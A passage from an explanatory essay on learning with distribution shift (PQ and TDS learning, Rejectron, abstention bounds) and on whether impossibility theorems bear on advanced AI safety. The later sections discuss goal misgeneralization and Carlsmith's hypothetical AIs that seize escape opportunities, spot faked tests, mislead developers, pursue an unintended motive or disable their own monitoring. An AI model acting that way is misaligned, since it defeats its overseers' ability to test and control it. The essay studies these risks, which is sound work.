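ERM can also do the search in step 2. The algorithm gives ERM each source input n + 1 times with h's label, and each accepted target input once with the opposite of h's label. A rule that disagrees with h on even one source input then makes n + 1 mistakes there, more than it could avoid on all n target inputs.

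Each round refuses more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm makes few mistakes because the true rule f agrees with h on the source sample and is therefore a candidate for c. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted target sample, the algorithm would not have stopped. It refuses few source inputs because it never refuses one from its sample, and fewer than 1/ε + 1 rules from H determine the refused region. By the usual VC argument, a region determined by so few rules rarely has a large source probability if a large source sample contains no point in it.

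With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 2ε on the target and a refusal rate of at most ε on the source, where ε = √(8V·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n, V is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of inputs from each domain. For V = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, these limits are 6.4 and 3.2 percent.

For some classes, this is far more data than necessary. A learner using threshold rules can refuse to classify scores between the highest one marked as spam and the lowest one marked as legitimate. It is then never wrong, and 212 labeled source messages, without any target data, are enough to keep its refusal rate on the source to 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the number of labels must grow in proportion to V/ε², compared with roughly V/ε when the domains are the same and some rule in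 the class is perfect.

A similar guarantee holds when an opponent chooses the target sample knowing both h and the algorithm. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues filled half the target with slightly altered copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a method that decides what to refuse without looking at target inputs, got all the copies wrong. A simplified form of their approach, which trains a second classifier to tell source from target inputs, refused mostly the altered copies.

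### How much of the target the learner answers

A learner that satisfies the definition may refuse nearly everything in a distant target. How much it must answer depends on how similar the domains are. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the total variation distance between the two domains. If 80 percent of the new mail is distributed like the old mail and 20 percent comes from half-known senders, a filter that refuses 3 percent of the old mail refuses at most 23 percent of the new. If the weight ratio is C, the refusal rate on the target is at most 1/C times the rate on the source. When the domains share no inputs, neither bound guarantees any answers.

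No learner could do better on the half-known senders, because in one of the two worlds it would be wrong about at least half of the messages it answered. But the definition also allows unnecessary refusals, such as refusing mail for the new user who hears only from close contacts, with scores above the old maximum of 0.8. Rejectron answers all this user's mail, because the thresholds that fit the old labels all classify it the same way.

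URejectron, a variant that ignores the labels, looks for any two rules that agree on the source sample but disagree on many target inputs. Such pairs make the divergence d large. The thresholds 0.8 and 1 are one example, so URejectron abstains on all the new mail. It also satisfies the guarantee, even though the old labels determine every answer.

A provider can use unlabeled messages to estimate the refusal rate on the new mail, but not the joint error λ. If the assumptions hold, an unfamiliar target therefore produces a high refusal rate rather than unnoticed mistakes. The learner may still abstain mainly on people whom the source data represent poorly. Goldwasser and colleagues cite commercial programs that often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned people in photographs, and conclude that in such cases it is better to collect more diverse data, or sometimes not to use machine learning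 at all.

### What the domains must still share

PQ learning allows any change in the inputs, but it assumes that a single rule from a known, small class labels both domains correctly. This is covariate shift with a joint error λ of zero. The twelve alternating points, where legitimate old mail has odd scores and new mail has the even scores from 0 to 10, show how much this assumption excludes.

If the labeling rule is a threshold, spam always scores lower than legitimate mail. A legitimate message with score 1 then makes every higher score legitimate too, which rules out the labeling in which all even scores are spam. Only score 0 remains in doubt, since thresholds 0 and 1 both fit the old mail. If ε is below 1/6, Rejectron abstains on the new messages with score 0 and labels the other five sixths correctly. If the threshold assumption is false and all the new mail is spam, Rejectron gets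 the same data and labels the same five sixths, all incorrectly.

Even small departures from the assumption weaken the possible guarantees. Suppose the best available rule has an error of 1 percent in each domain. For some class of VC dimension 1, no learner can then guarantee that source refusals and target errors add up to less than 3.5 percent, however much data it has. Rejectron's guarantee is much weaker. Even with unlimited data, it allows errors on up to 30 percent of the target and refusals on up to 57 percent of the source, and the algorithm needs the 1 percent figure as an input.

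### Accepting or rejecting the whole target

Rejectron relies on ERM, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) sought faster algorithms by allowing a coarser kind of refusal. In their model, *TDS learning*, the learner either rejects the whole target or accepts it and outputs a rule for all its inputs.

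| | PQ learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner may refuse | Individual inputs | The whole target |
| Limit on mistakes | Wrong answers on at most a share ε of the target | If it accepts, error at most ε on the target |
| When it must answer | On all but a share ε of the source | When source and target inputs have the same distribution |

A TDS learner may thus reject a target that differs only trivially from the source. A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner if it accepts the target only when it abstains on few of the target's inputs.

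The main TDS algorithm compares the *moments* (averages of products of features) of the source and target domains up to some fixed degree. If any moment differs noticeably, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts labels from the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough moments match, polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target.

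The true rule is not a polynomial, so the proof needs two low-degree polynomials that bound it everywhere, one from below and one from above. If the average squared gap between them is small on the source, matching moments make it small on the target too.

This yields efficient algorithms for several classes when the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of features k. But for convex sets, any TDS learner needs time exponential in k, whereas ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √k. When no rule is perfect in both domains, Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of a constant times the joint error λ, plus ε, and prove that no TDS learner can avoid a term proportional to λ.

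### Turning whole rejections into single refusals

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any TDS learner that works for every source can be converted into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time. This holds even though a PQ learner must decide which of a target's inputs to refuse, which seems much harder than rejecting the whole target.

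If the TDS learner accepts, its rule satisfies the PQ guarantee with no refusals. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the two domains from a sample of m target inputs. Suppose we replace m source inputs with target inputs one at a time. The probability of acceptance falls substantially over the m replacements, so at least one replacement accounts for at least 1/m of the fall. With the other inputs fixed, that step gives a test on a single input that distinguishes source from target slightly better than chance.

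The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each region. It ends with three kinds of region:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses its rule.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from the target, it refuses them, which costs few source refusals.
- Where nearly all the inputs come from the source, it can give any answer, because few target inputs are affected.

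The conversion runs the TDS learner on the source distribution restricted to regions, so the learner must work on those restricted distributions too. A normal distribution restricted to a region is no longer normal, so the conversion does not automatically apply to the 2023 algorithms designed for normally distributed inputs.

The equivalence also transfers hardness results from PQ learning to TDS learning. When the source distribution is arbitrary, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces within one domain. It is a long-standing open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn an intersection of even two halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues conclude that efficient TDS learning requires assumptions about the source distribution.

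They also show that the learner can avoid this difficulty if it can request labels for inputs it makes up before it sees the target. With these labels, it can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time for any source. It estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of random points and answers only on inputs that lie clearly on one side. It then rescales the remaining source inputs so that a sizable fraction of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats until few are left.

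### Faster PQ learning for known sources

A *DNF formula* is an "or" of "and" conditions, such as "spam if it has a link and an unknown sender, or an attachment and no subject line". *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster PQ learner for such formulas when every combination of k yes-or-no features is equally common in the source. For formulas of size s and a constant error, the running time falls from about k^√s to k raised to a multiple of log² s, which nearly matches the time for learning without a shift. The gain is asymptotic. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the two exponents are equal (256) at s = 65,536.

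The algorithm first learns a rule from the source. It then searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the accepted target inputs that the rule labels 1 is more than R times the value expected from the source. When it finds one, the inputs with the most extreme values of the polynomial are more than R times as common in the accepted target as in the source, and the algorithm refuses them. It does the same for inputs labeled 0. Every refusal removes at least R times as much of the target as of the source, so the algorithm refuses at most about a 1/R fraction of the source.

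Once the search finds no such polynomial, the rule's target error on accepted inputs is at most roughly R times its source error, provided some rule in the class makes no errors in either domain. R plays the same role as 1/C for overlapping domains, except that the algorithm enforces the limit, which would otherwise have to be assumed. If the best rule has an error of 1 percent in each domain, a source refusal rate of 14 percent gives a target error of about 15 percent. These error bounds are much better than Rejectron's, but they hold only for well-behaved source distributions and classes with suitable polynomials.

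### Stopping partway through a task

A system that takes a sequence of actions can reach situations its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner gets an expert's situations and actions from a training environment, but only the expert's situations from a test environment. For example, a developer might have steering records from its own cars and dashcam video from another city. The learner outputs a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The rule must rarely stop the policy in the training environment. In the test environment, the policy's cost before stopping may exceed the expert's over the same period by at most ε.

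Applying Rejectron separately at each of a task's H steps would require the error at each step to be H times smaller, and so about H² times as many demonstrations (10,000 times as many for 100 steps). Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by judging whole sequences. It picks a base policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of other policies that also fit them, called validators. It follows the base policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

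A small set of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. The challenger is no more likely than any validator to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so it disagrees before all the validators at most 1 percent of the time. A game-theoretic argument then shows that some way of choosing validators at random achieves the same bound against every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. The number of validators does not depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. If the total cost of a task is bounded and the policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed grows with 1/ε² but not with H. For policies that choose actions at random, it must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, even for a single step.

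The guarantee covers only the loss incurred before the learner stops, and stopping itself adds no loss. A car trained on dry roads can therefore satisfy the guarantee by pulling over at the start of every journey in snow.

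## Whether worst-case theorems matter for real and advanced AI systems

Spam filters work for most new users, and standard training holds up well on unseen domains in benchmarks such as DomainBed. A practitioner might therefore set the impossibility theorems aside, arguing that they cover every possible world, however absurd, while the actual world is regular and trained networks share its regularities. If so, a network trained on enough varied data should usually be right in a new setting, and the worlds in which it fails are of only mathematical interest.

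### Two ordinary worlds are enough

Wolpert's theorem averages over all labelings, and nearly all of them look random. A two-worlds argument requires only two worlds, and both can be ordinary. For the user who hears only from half-known senders, the correct threshold is 0.4 in one world and 0.6 in the other, and neither rule is stranger than the other. Assuming that the world is regular rules out nearly all of the 288 quintillion labelings in the 19-input example, but not pairs like this one.

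The theorem of Yang and colleagues about splits into seen and unseen inputs needs only three rules, which can be arbitrarily simple, but it also needs an adversary to choose which inputs the learner sees. No adversary chooses real training data, but the data are not a random sample of the inputs that matter either. Developers train on inputs that are short, easy or cheap to collect, then use the system on longer or harder ones. Models that fit five-digit addition perfectly often fail on six-digit numbers, even though nobody chose that split to make them fail.

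### How far regularity goes

The labels of real datasets are compressible, which is good evidence that the world is regular. Ebtekar and colleagues add a reason why we never have to take the vast majority of labelings seriously as alternatives. In their example with 19 inputs, it is easy to write a program that settles on f₁(x) = x after seeing only that the input 4 has the label 4. No comparable program settles on the cubic f₂ before it has seen all three examples, because its author would have to build in information equivalent to those examples. Most of the other labelings that fit the data look random on the remaining inputs, since no computation we could run would find a pattern in them.

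This explains why we are right to ignore f₂, but not why the next domain should continue the pattern of the last one. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of the Sun, which has risen every day so far but may one day engulf the Earth as a red giant. Past sunrises give no hint of this, but astronomers can predict it from other evidence, including what they know about other stars. A regular world helps a learner whose data reveal the regularity that matters in the target domain, but the theorems concern learners who lack such data.

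### Which regularities networks share

Ebtekar and colleagues call misleading the common explanation that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function, since methods based on Gaussian kernels and even histograms can do the same. A network that can represent the right rule may still learn a wrong one that fits the training data equally well.

The success also doesn't come mainly from regularities that engineers built in. In image recognition, convolutional networks, which assume little more than that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, overtook methods with hand-designed features. Models with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced them. The remaining explanation is some general preference, perhaps for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Jacot that, under certain assumptions, links a measure of the size of a network's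 weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training keeps that measure small. Ebtekar and colleagues also leave open how much of the design of today's language models is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting text.

Experiments from 2026 on new domains found mixed results, sometimes within the same paper. The income classifier of Aaronson and colleagues transferred from California to Texas much better when it used few census columns than when it used many, and the sine network of Aguilar and colleagues extrapolated with one encoding of the input but not with the other. In both cases, the two versions did about equally well on the source domain. So a network with a particular encoding matches only some of the world's regularities, and you cannot always tell which ones from its results on the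 source.

### Averaging over plausible worlds

Another way to answer the objection about absurd worlds is to weight the worlds by how plausible they are. Dong and colleagues draw a source, a distribution of target inputs and a labeling rule jointly from a distribution π, which the learner knows. The learner gets labeled source inputs and unlabeled target inputs, and they measure its average error over all the draws.

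Given the data, Bayes' rule turns π into a probability for each label of each target input. The best learner gives every input its most probable label. Its error, e*, is the average probability that this label is wrong, and no learner can have a lower one. Dong and colleagues also measure the remaining uncertainty about the target labels by their average entropy, U, in bits. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 contributes 1 bit, and a certain label contributes nothing. With two labels, the error of every learner is at least

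U²/4 + e*².

The bound follows from the fact that a coin that lands heads with probability p has an entropy of at most 2√(p(1 − p)) bits. This expression is concave in p, so averaging over the target inputs gives U ≤ 2√(e*(1 − e*)). Squaring both sides gives the bound for the best learner, and therefore for every learner.

The case of the half-known senders is a rescaled version of one of the paper's examples. The old mail contains no scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the new mail is spread evenly over that range, and the provider considers every threshold in the range equally likely. The old mail fits all these thresholds, so it does not change their probabilities. A message with a score of 0.45 is spam if the threshold is higher than that, which has a probability of 75 percent, so the best answer is "spam" and it is wrong 25 percent of the time. At 0.5 any answer is wrong half the time, and near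 the ends of the range the best answer is almost always right. The best learner uses the threshold 0.5 and misclassifies an average of 25 percent of the new mail. U is 0.72 bits, so the bound is 0.72²/4 + 0.25², or about 19 percent.

In the worst case, with the true threshold at 0.4 or 0.6, the same learner is wrong about half the new mail. Its average error over the possible thresholds is 25 percent, and more old mail of the same kind would not reduce it. If the old mail also covered scores up to 0.45 and from 0.55, a large sample would locate the threshold exactly in half of the possible cases and narrow its range in the rest. The best learner's average error would then be about 6 percent.

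If π weights every labeling equally, U is 1, e* is 1/2, and the bound is exactly 1/2. The no-free-lunch theorem is this special case.

The bound itself is of limited use. With two labels, its formula includes e*, the lowest possible error, so anyone who can compute the bound already knows a more useful number. The bound is also loosest where a safety engineer would most want it tight. If one answer has a probability of 99 percent on every target input, the lowest possible error is 1 percent, but the bound is under 0.2 percent. For more than two labels, Dong and colleagues prove a different bound that does not include e*, but it is uninformative unless U exceeds 1 bit.

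U is more useful as a measure of difficulty. A learner that knows π can estimate U from unlabeled target inputs. With two labels and 1,000 new messages, the probability that the estimate is more than 0.05 bits too high is less than 1 percent. U can also be 0 when the divergence d is at its maximum. Suppose every mailbox has its own range of scores, the cutoff always lies in the middle of the range, and spam is on the same side in every mailbox. Even if the old and new ranges don't overlap, the unlabeled new messages show where the middle is, and a single labeled old message (unless it lies exactly on the cutoff) shows which side is spam.

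This last example works only because the provider knows how cutoffs and ranges go together and can build that knowledge into π. Dong and colleagues concede that practitioners often cannot specify π precisely, but hope that they sometimes can, for example when two related graphical models describe the source and the target. Average-case analysis is the right tool for a provider who has such knowledge, but a provider without it would be replacing an unproved assumption that excludes bad worlds with an unproved estimate of how common they are.

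### Goals that agree in training

The same ambiguity arises for systems that choose actions, which must also learn what goal to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe AI systems that competently pursue an unintended goal that led to good performance throughout training. They distinguish this from specification gaming, which results from a flawed specification, because goal misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is correct. They found examples in deep learning systems in several domains, but their argument that it could lead to a catastrophe rests on hypothetical cases.

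*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the problem with a video game agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the end of a level coincides with collecting the coin, so the agent learns to go to the end. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still heads for the end.

We can read this as a two-worlds argument. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, and rewarded it for that instead of for getting the coin, could have used the same training levels and given the same rewards. No learner could tell from this data which goal the designer intended. A training level with the coin in another place would distinguish the two goals, just as a single marked message from the new user determines the correct threshold for half-known senders.

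An agent may also fail in a new setting because it is incompetent there, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization. To show why this differs from pursuing the wrong goal, the paper describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that estimates the reward. Better predictions would normally make the agent more competent in new settings, but if the reward model is biased, they also make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

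The claim that networks share the world's regularities therefore gives weaker support here than it did for classification. Learning more physics helps a network predict where a jump will land, but which of two goals its designers intended is not a regularity of the physical world. Simplicity doesn't help much either, because "go to the end" is about as simple as "get the coin".

The game's designers have an advantage over the spam provider, who does not know the right labels for the new mail. The designers know exactly what they want the agent to do and are uncertain only about which rule the agent learned. They can find out by moving the coin and watching what the agent does. The theorems limit what a learner can infer from its data, but they don't prevent a designer from testing what the learner has learned.

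### Inputs that nobody can test

That remedy fails when the informative test is dangerous. In the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith considers what he calls dangerous inputs, which give a system a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers who rely on the system to turn down such opportunities cannot check beforehand that it will, because the consequences of a failed test could be irreversible. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

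In the terms used for mailboxes, the source consists of safe inputs and the target of dangerous ones. By definition they share no inputs, so the weight ratio C is 0 and no guarantee based on overlap applies. The source labels may also be unreliable, since people can't always judge whether an AI system's complicated work followed their instructions. Some safe inputs are also unavailable, such as genuine evidence that someone has cured cancer. As systems become more capable, fewer inputs remain safe. For example, an AI skilled enough at manipulation may be dangerous in any long conversation.

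Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, describe the difficulty similarly in a passage quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They say that developers can safely test an AI only when it does not correctly see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, but the AI that matters is one that does. This difference is like the corner pixel in the example of cats and dogs, whose color changes between training and use. But a cat classifier has nothing to gain from the pixel, whereas an AI that pursues almost any long-term goal could use a real opportunity to gain power. The general preference for simple rules, which makes us confident about the pixel, is therefore weaker reassurance about such an AI.

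Carlsmith does not conclude that the problem is hopeless. In one of his examples, developers have trained an AI not to press an always-available button that gives it more computing power. The AI has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, but the developers can first test it on fans of other teams held out from training. If it never presses the button with those fans, he sees no special reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans, as long as it is not trying to mislead its developers.

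This is the assumption that domains are drawn from one population, and it lets us bound the chance of an unexpected failure. Suppose that fans of ten teams are absent from training, the developers test the AI with nine of the groups, and all ten groups are interchangeable with respect to its behavior. The chance that it passes all nine tests and then fails with the tenth group is at most 1 in 10, since any of the ten was equally likely to come last. With 99 test groups, it is at most 1 in 100. No comparable bound holds for dangerous inputs, because they are not interchangeable with safe ones. Carlsmith acknowledges this limit and expects it to matter most when the AI's capabilities grow at the same time as its opportunities.

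Developers could also fake a dangerous input and see what the AI does, which would turn part of the target into source data. Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on this, because an AI smarter than its testers may recognize the fake. They could instead study the network's internal workings. Two networks that behave alike on every training input may compute their answers differently, and inspection could reveal the difference. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, since they cover learners that see only inputs and labels. The obstacles are practical for now. Current methods explain only a small part of what large networks do, and the reasoning a language model writes down is not always what determines its answer. Carlsmith adds that some of what a network computes may have no explanation short enough for people to follow.

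### The reply that training generalizes well anyway

A second essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), answers Yudkowsky and Soares directly. Carlsmith reads much of their case as a general argument that machine learning cannot ensure good behavior outside the training data, because too many functions fit any limited dataset. He thinks this argument proves too much, since it would also apply to image classifiers, which often work well on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Classifiers make mistakes on deliberately altered images that would not fool a person, which shows that they do not classify as people do, but they are still reliable enough for many uses. He thinks choosing actions that follow an instruction may not be harder, in principle, than choosing pictures that contain a cat.

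He also gives a reason to expect a favorable bias. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before any training aims at their behavior. A goal expressed in those concepts is then easier to learn than it would be for a system that had to invent them, although, as he notes, knowing what honesty means does not make a system honest.

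The evidence for this reply is weak. Carlsmith writes that current chatbots generalize fairly well to new situations, but he cites no measurement of how well, and he admits that he is no expert on the experiments with image classifiers. He was about to join Anthropic, which develops such chatbots, though he wrote in his own name. He fairly objects that people who count strange behavior by chatbots as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the absence of more such behavior as evidence that it is easier. But both kinds of evidence come from inputs on which failure was tolerable. Applying them to dangerous inputs assumes that the two kinds of input are alike in the relevant way, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with motives unlike ours is harder to predict, and he calls relying on such systems to turn down power "extremely dangerous" even though he thinks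 it might work.

### No guarantee, likely failure and catastrophic failure

Much of this dispute fails to distinguish three claims: that data alone cannot guarantee good behavior in a new domain, that bad behavior there is likely, and that it would be catastrophic. Another of Carlsmith's examples helps to separate them. In it, one AI is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", an invented concept that produces honest behavior in all training and testing but differs from honesty in certain other cases.

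The theorems support the claim that there is no guarantee an AI will generalize well to unseen domains. If training could produce either of two motives and no training case distinguishes them, we cannot tell from the data which one the AI has, even with more data of the same kind.

The probability of failure depends on the chance that training produces schmonesty and the chance that the AI then meets a case where the two concepts differ. The theorems give neither. Counting the concepts that fit the data does not give the first, because it treats them all as equally probable, which is the step in Wolpert's argument that Sterkenburg and Grünwald rejected. If training produces schmonesty one time in ten, and the two concepts differ in one case in a hundred, the AI acts dishonestly in 0.1 percent of cases on average. With other numbers, the result could be close to zero or close to one. The lower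 bound of 1/2 in many of the theorems does not estimate the failure rate either, because it assumes two worlds that disagree about the whole target.

The theorems count errors without weighing their consequences, so a lost newsletter counts as much as an AI disabling its own monitoring. Showing that failure would be catastrophic therefore requires a separate argument about consequences. Carlsmith points out that strange motives imply strange behavior on some inputs, but not that the AI will seek power on the inputs it actually meets. He needs only that, on those inputs, the AI either follows its instructions or does something odd but not disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares reach their conclusion using further premises, such as that the AI will have long-term goals and will be able to take over the world.

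A small chance of failure per decision can make failure likely over many decisions. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, it will almost certainly make at least one such mistake. When a single failure is unacceptable, average error is the wrong measure and it is reasonable to demand a guarantee. The impossibility theorems then matter a great deal, because they show that more safe data cannot provide that guarantee. It has to come from an assumption about the AI, knowledge of its internal workings, or limits on what it can do.

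### From no free lunch to inevitable hallucination

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) argues that language models are certain to hallucinate, meaning to produce fluent but false statements. This is a stronger claim than that they have no guarantee of generalizing correctly. Xu treats a model as a mapping from a text to a continuation, and argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that no such mapping is better than another without assumptions about the test cases. An intelligent system, however, has to work in an open world, where time, space and tasks are unbounded and the future may not resemble the past. Xu concludes that false generalizations beyond the training data are inevitable, although statements that contradict the data can be corrected one by one.

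If the future may differ from the past, it follows only that the model may be wrong and that nobody can guarantee otherwise. The theorem establishes that every learner fails in some possible world, which may not be ours. Xu cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day it is slaughtered. But a turkey kept as a pet for life would make the same prediction from the same data and be right every time.

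Xu's own distinctions narrow the claim further. He classes errors caused by a change in the world as outdated knowledge, not hallucination, although the possibility of such change is a large part of what makes his world open. He also rejects an earlier proof that hallucination is inevitable, partly because real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and a large enough training set could in theory contain them all. But a model that had seen every case would have nothing left to generalize about, so this objection would rule out false generalizations too. The remaining claim is that training data are incomplete in practice. This is true, but it implies nothing about how often a model will be wrong.

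Xu reports that Suzuki and colleagues answered that earlier proof by proving that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with enough good data and suitable algorithms, even if hallucinations remain unavoidable on infinitely many inputs. The two results are compatible. For example, a model that is wrong about every question longer than a million words and right about all the others fails on infinitely many inputs, but its users would hardly ever notice. Xu accepts Suzuki and colleagues' result for test questions that resemble the training data, but denies that questions in the open world do.

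The theorems also assume that the learner must answer. Xu concedes that a model can avoid many errors by replying "I don't know", but he objects that a system which did this for everything outside its records would be no more than a database. In his example, a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. It can do so without risk of error, because the two facts determine the answer. A learner that abstains only when the rules consistent with its data disagree would answer this question. Such learners have guarantees for small classes of rules, but no one has shown how to extend those guarantees to a language model.

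Xu is right that a second model trained to detect hallucinations faces the same problem, since it has to generalize too. It can still reduce the number of errors, as a second classifier did in Goldwasser and colleagues' experiment with handwritten letters.
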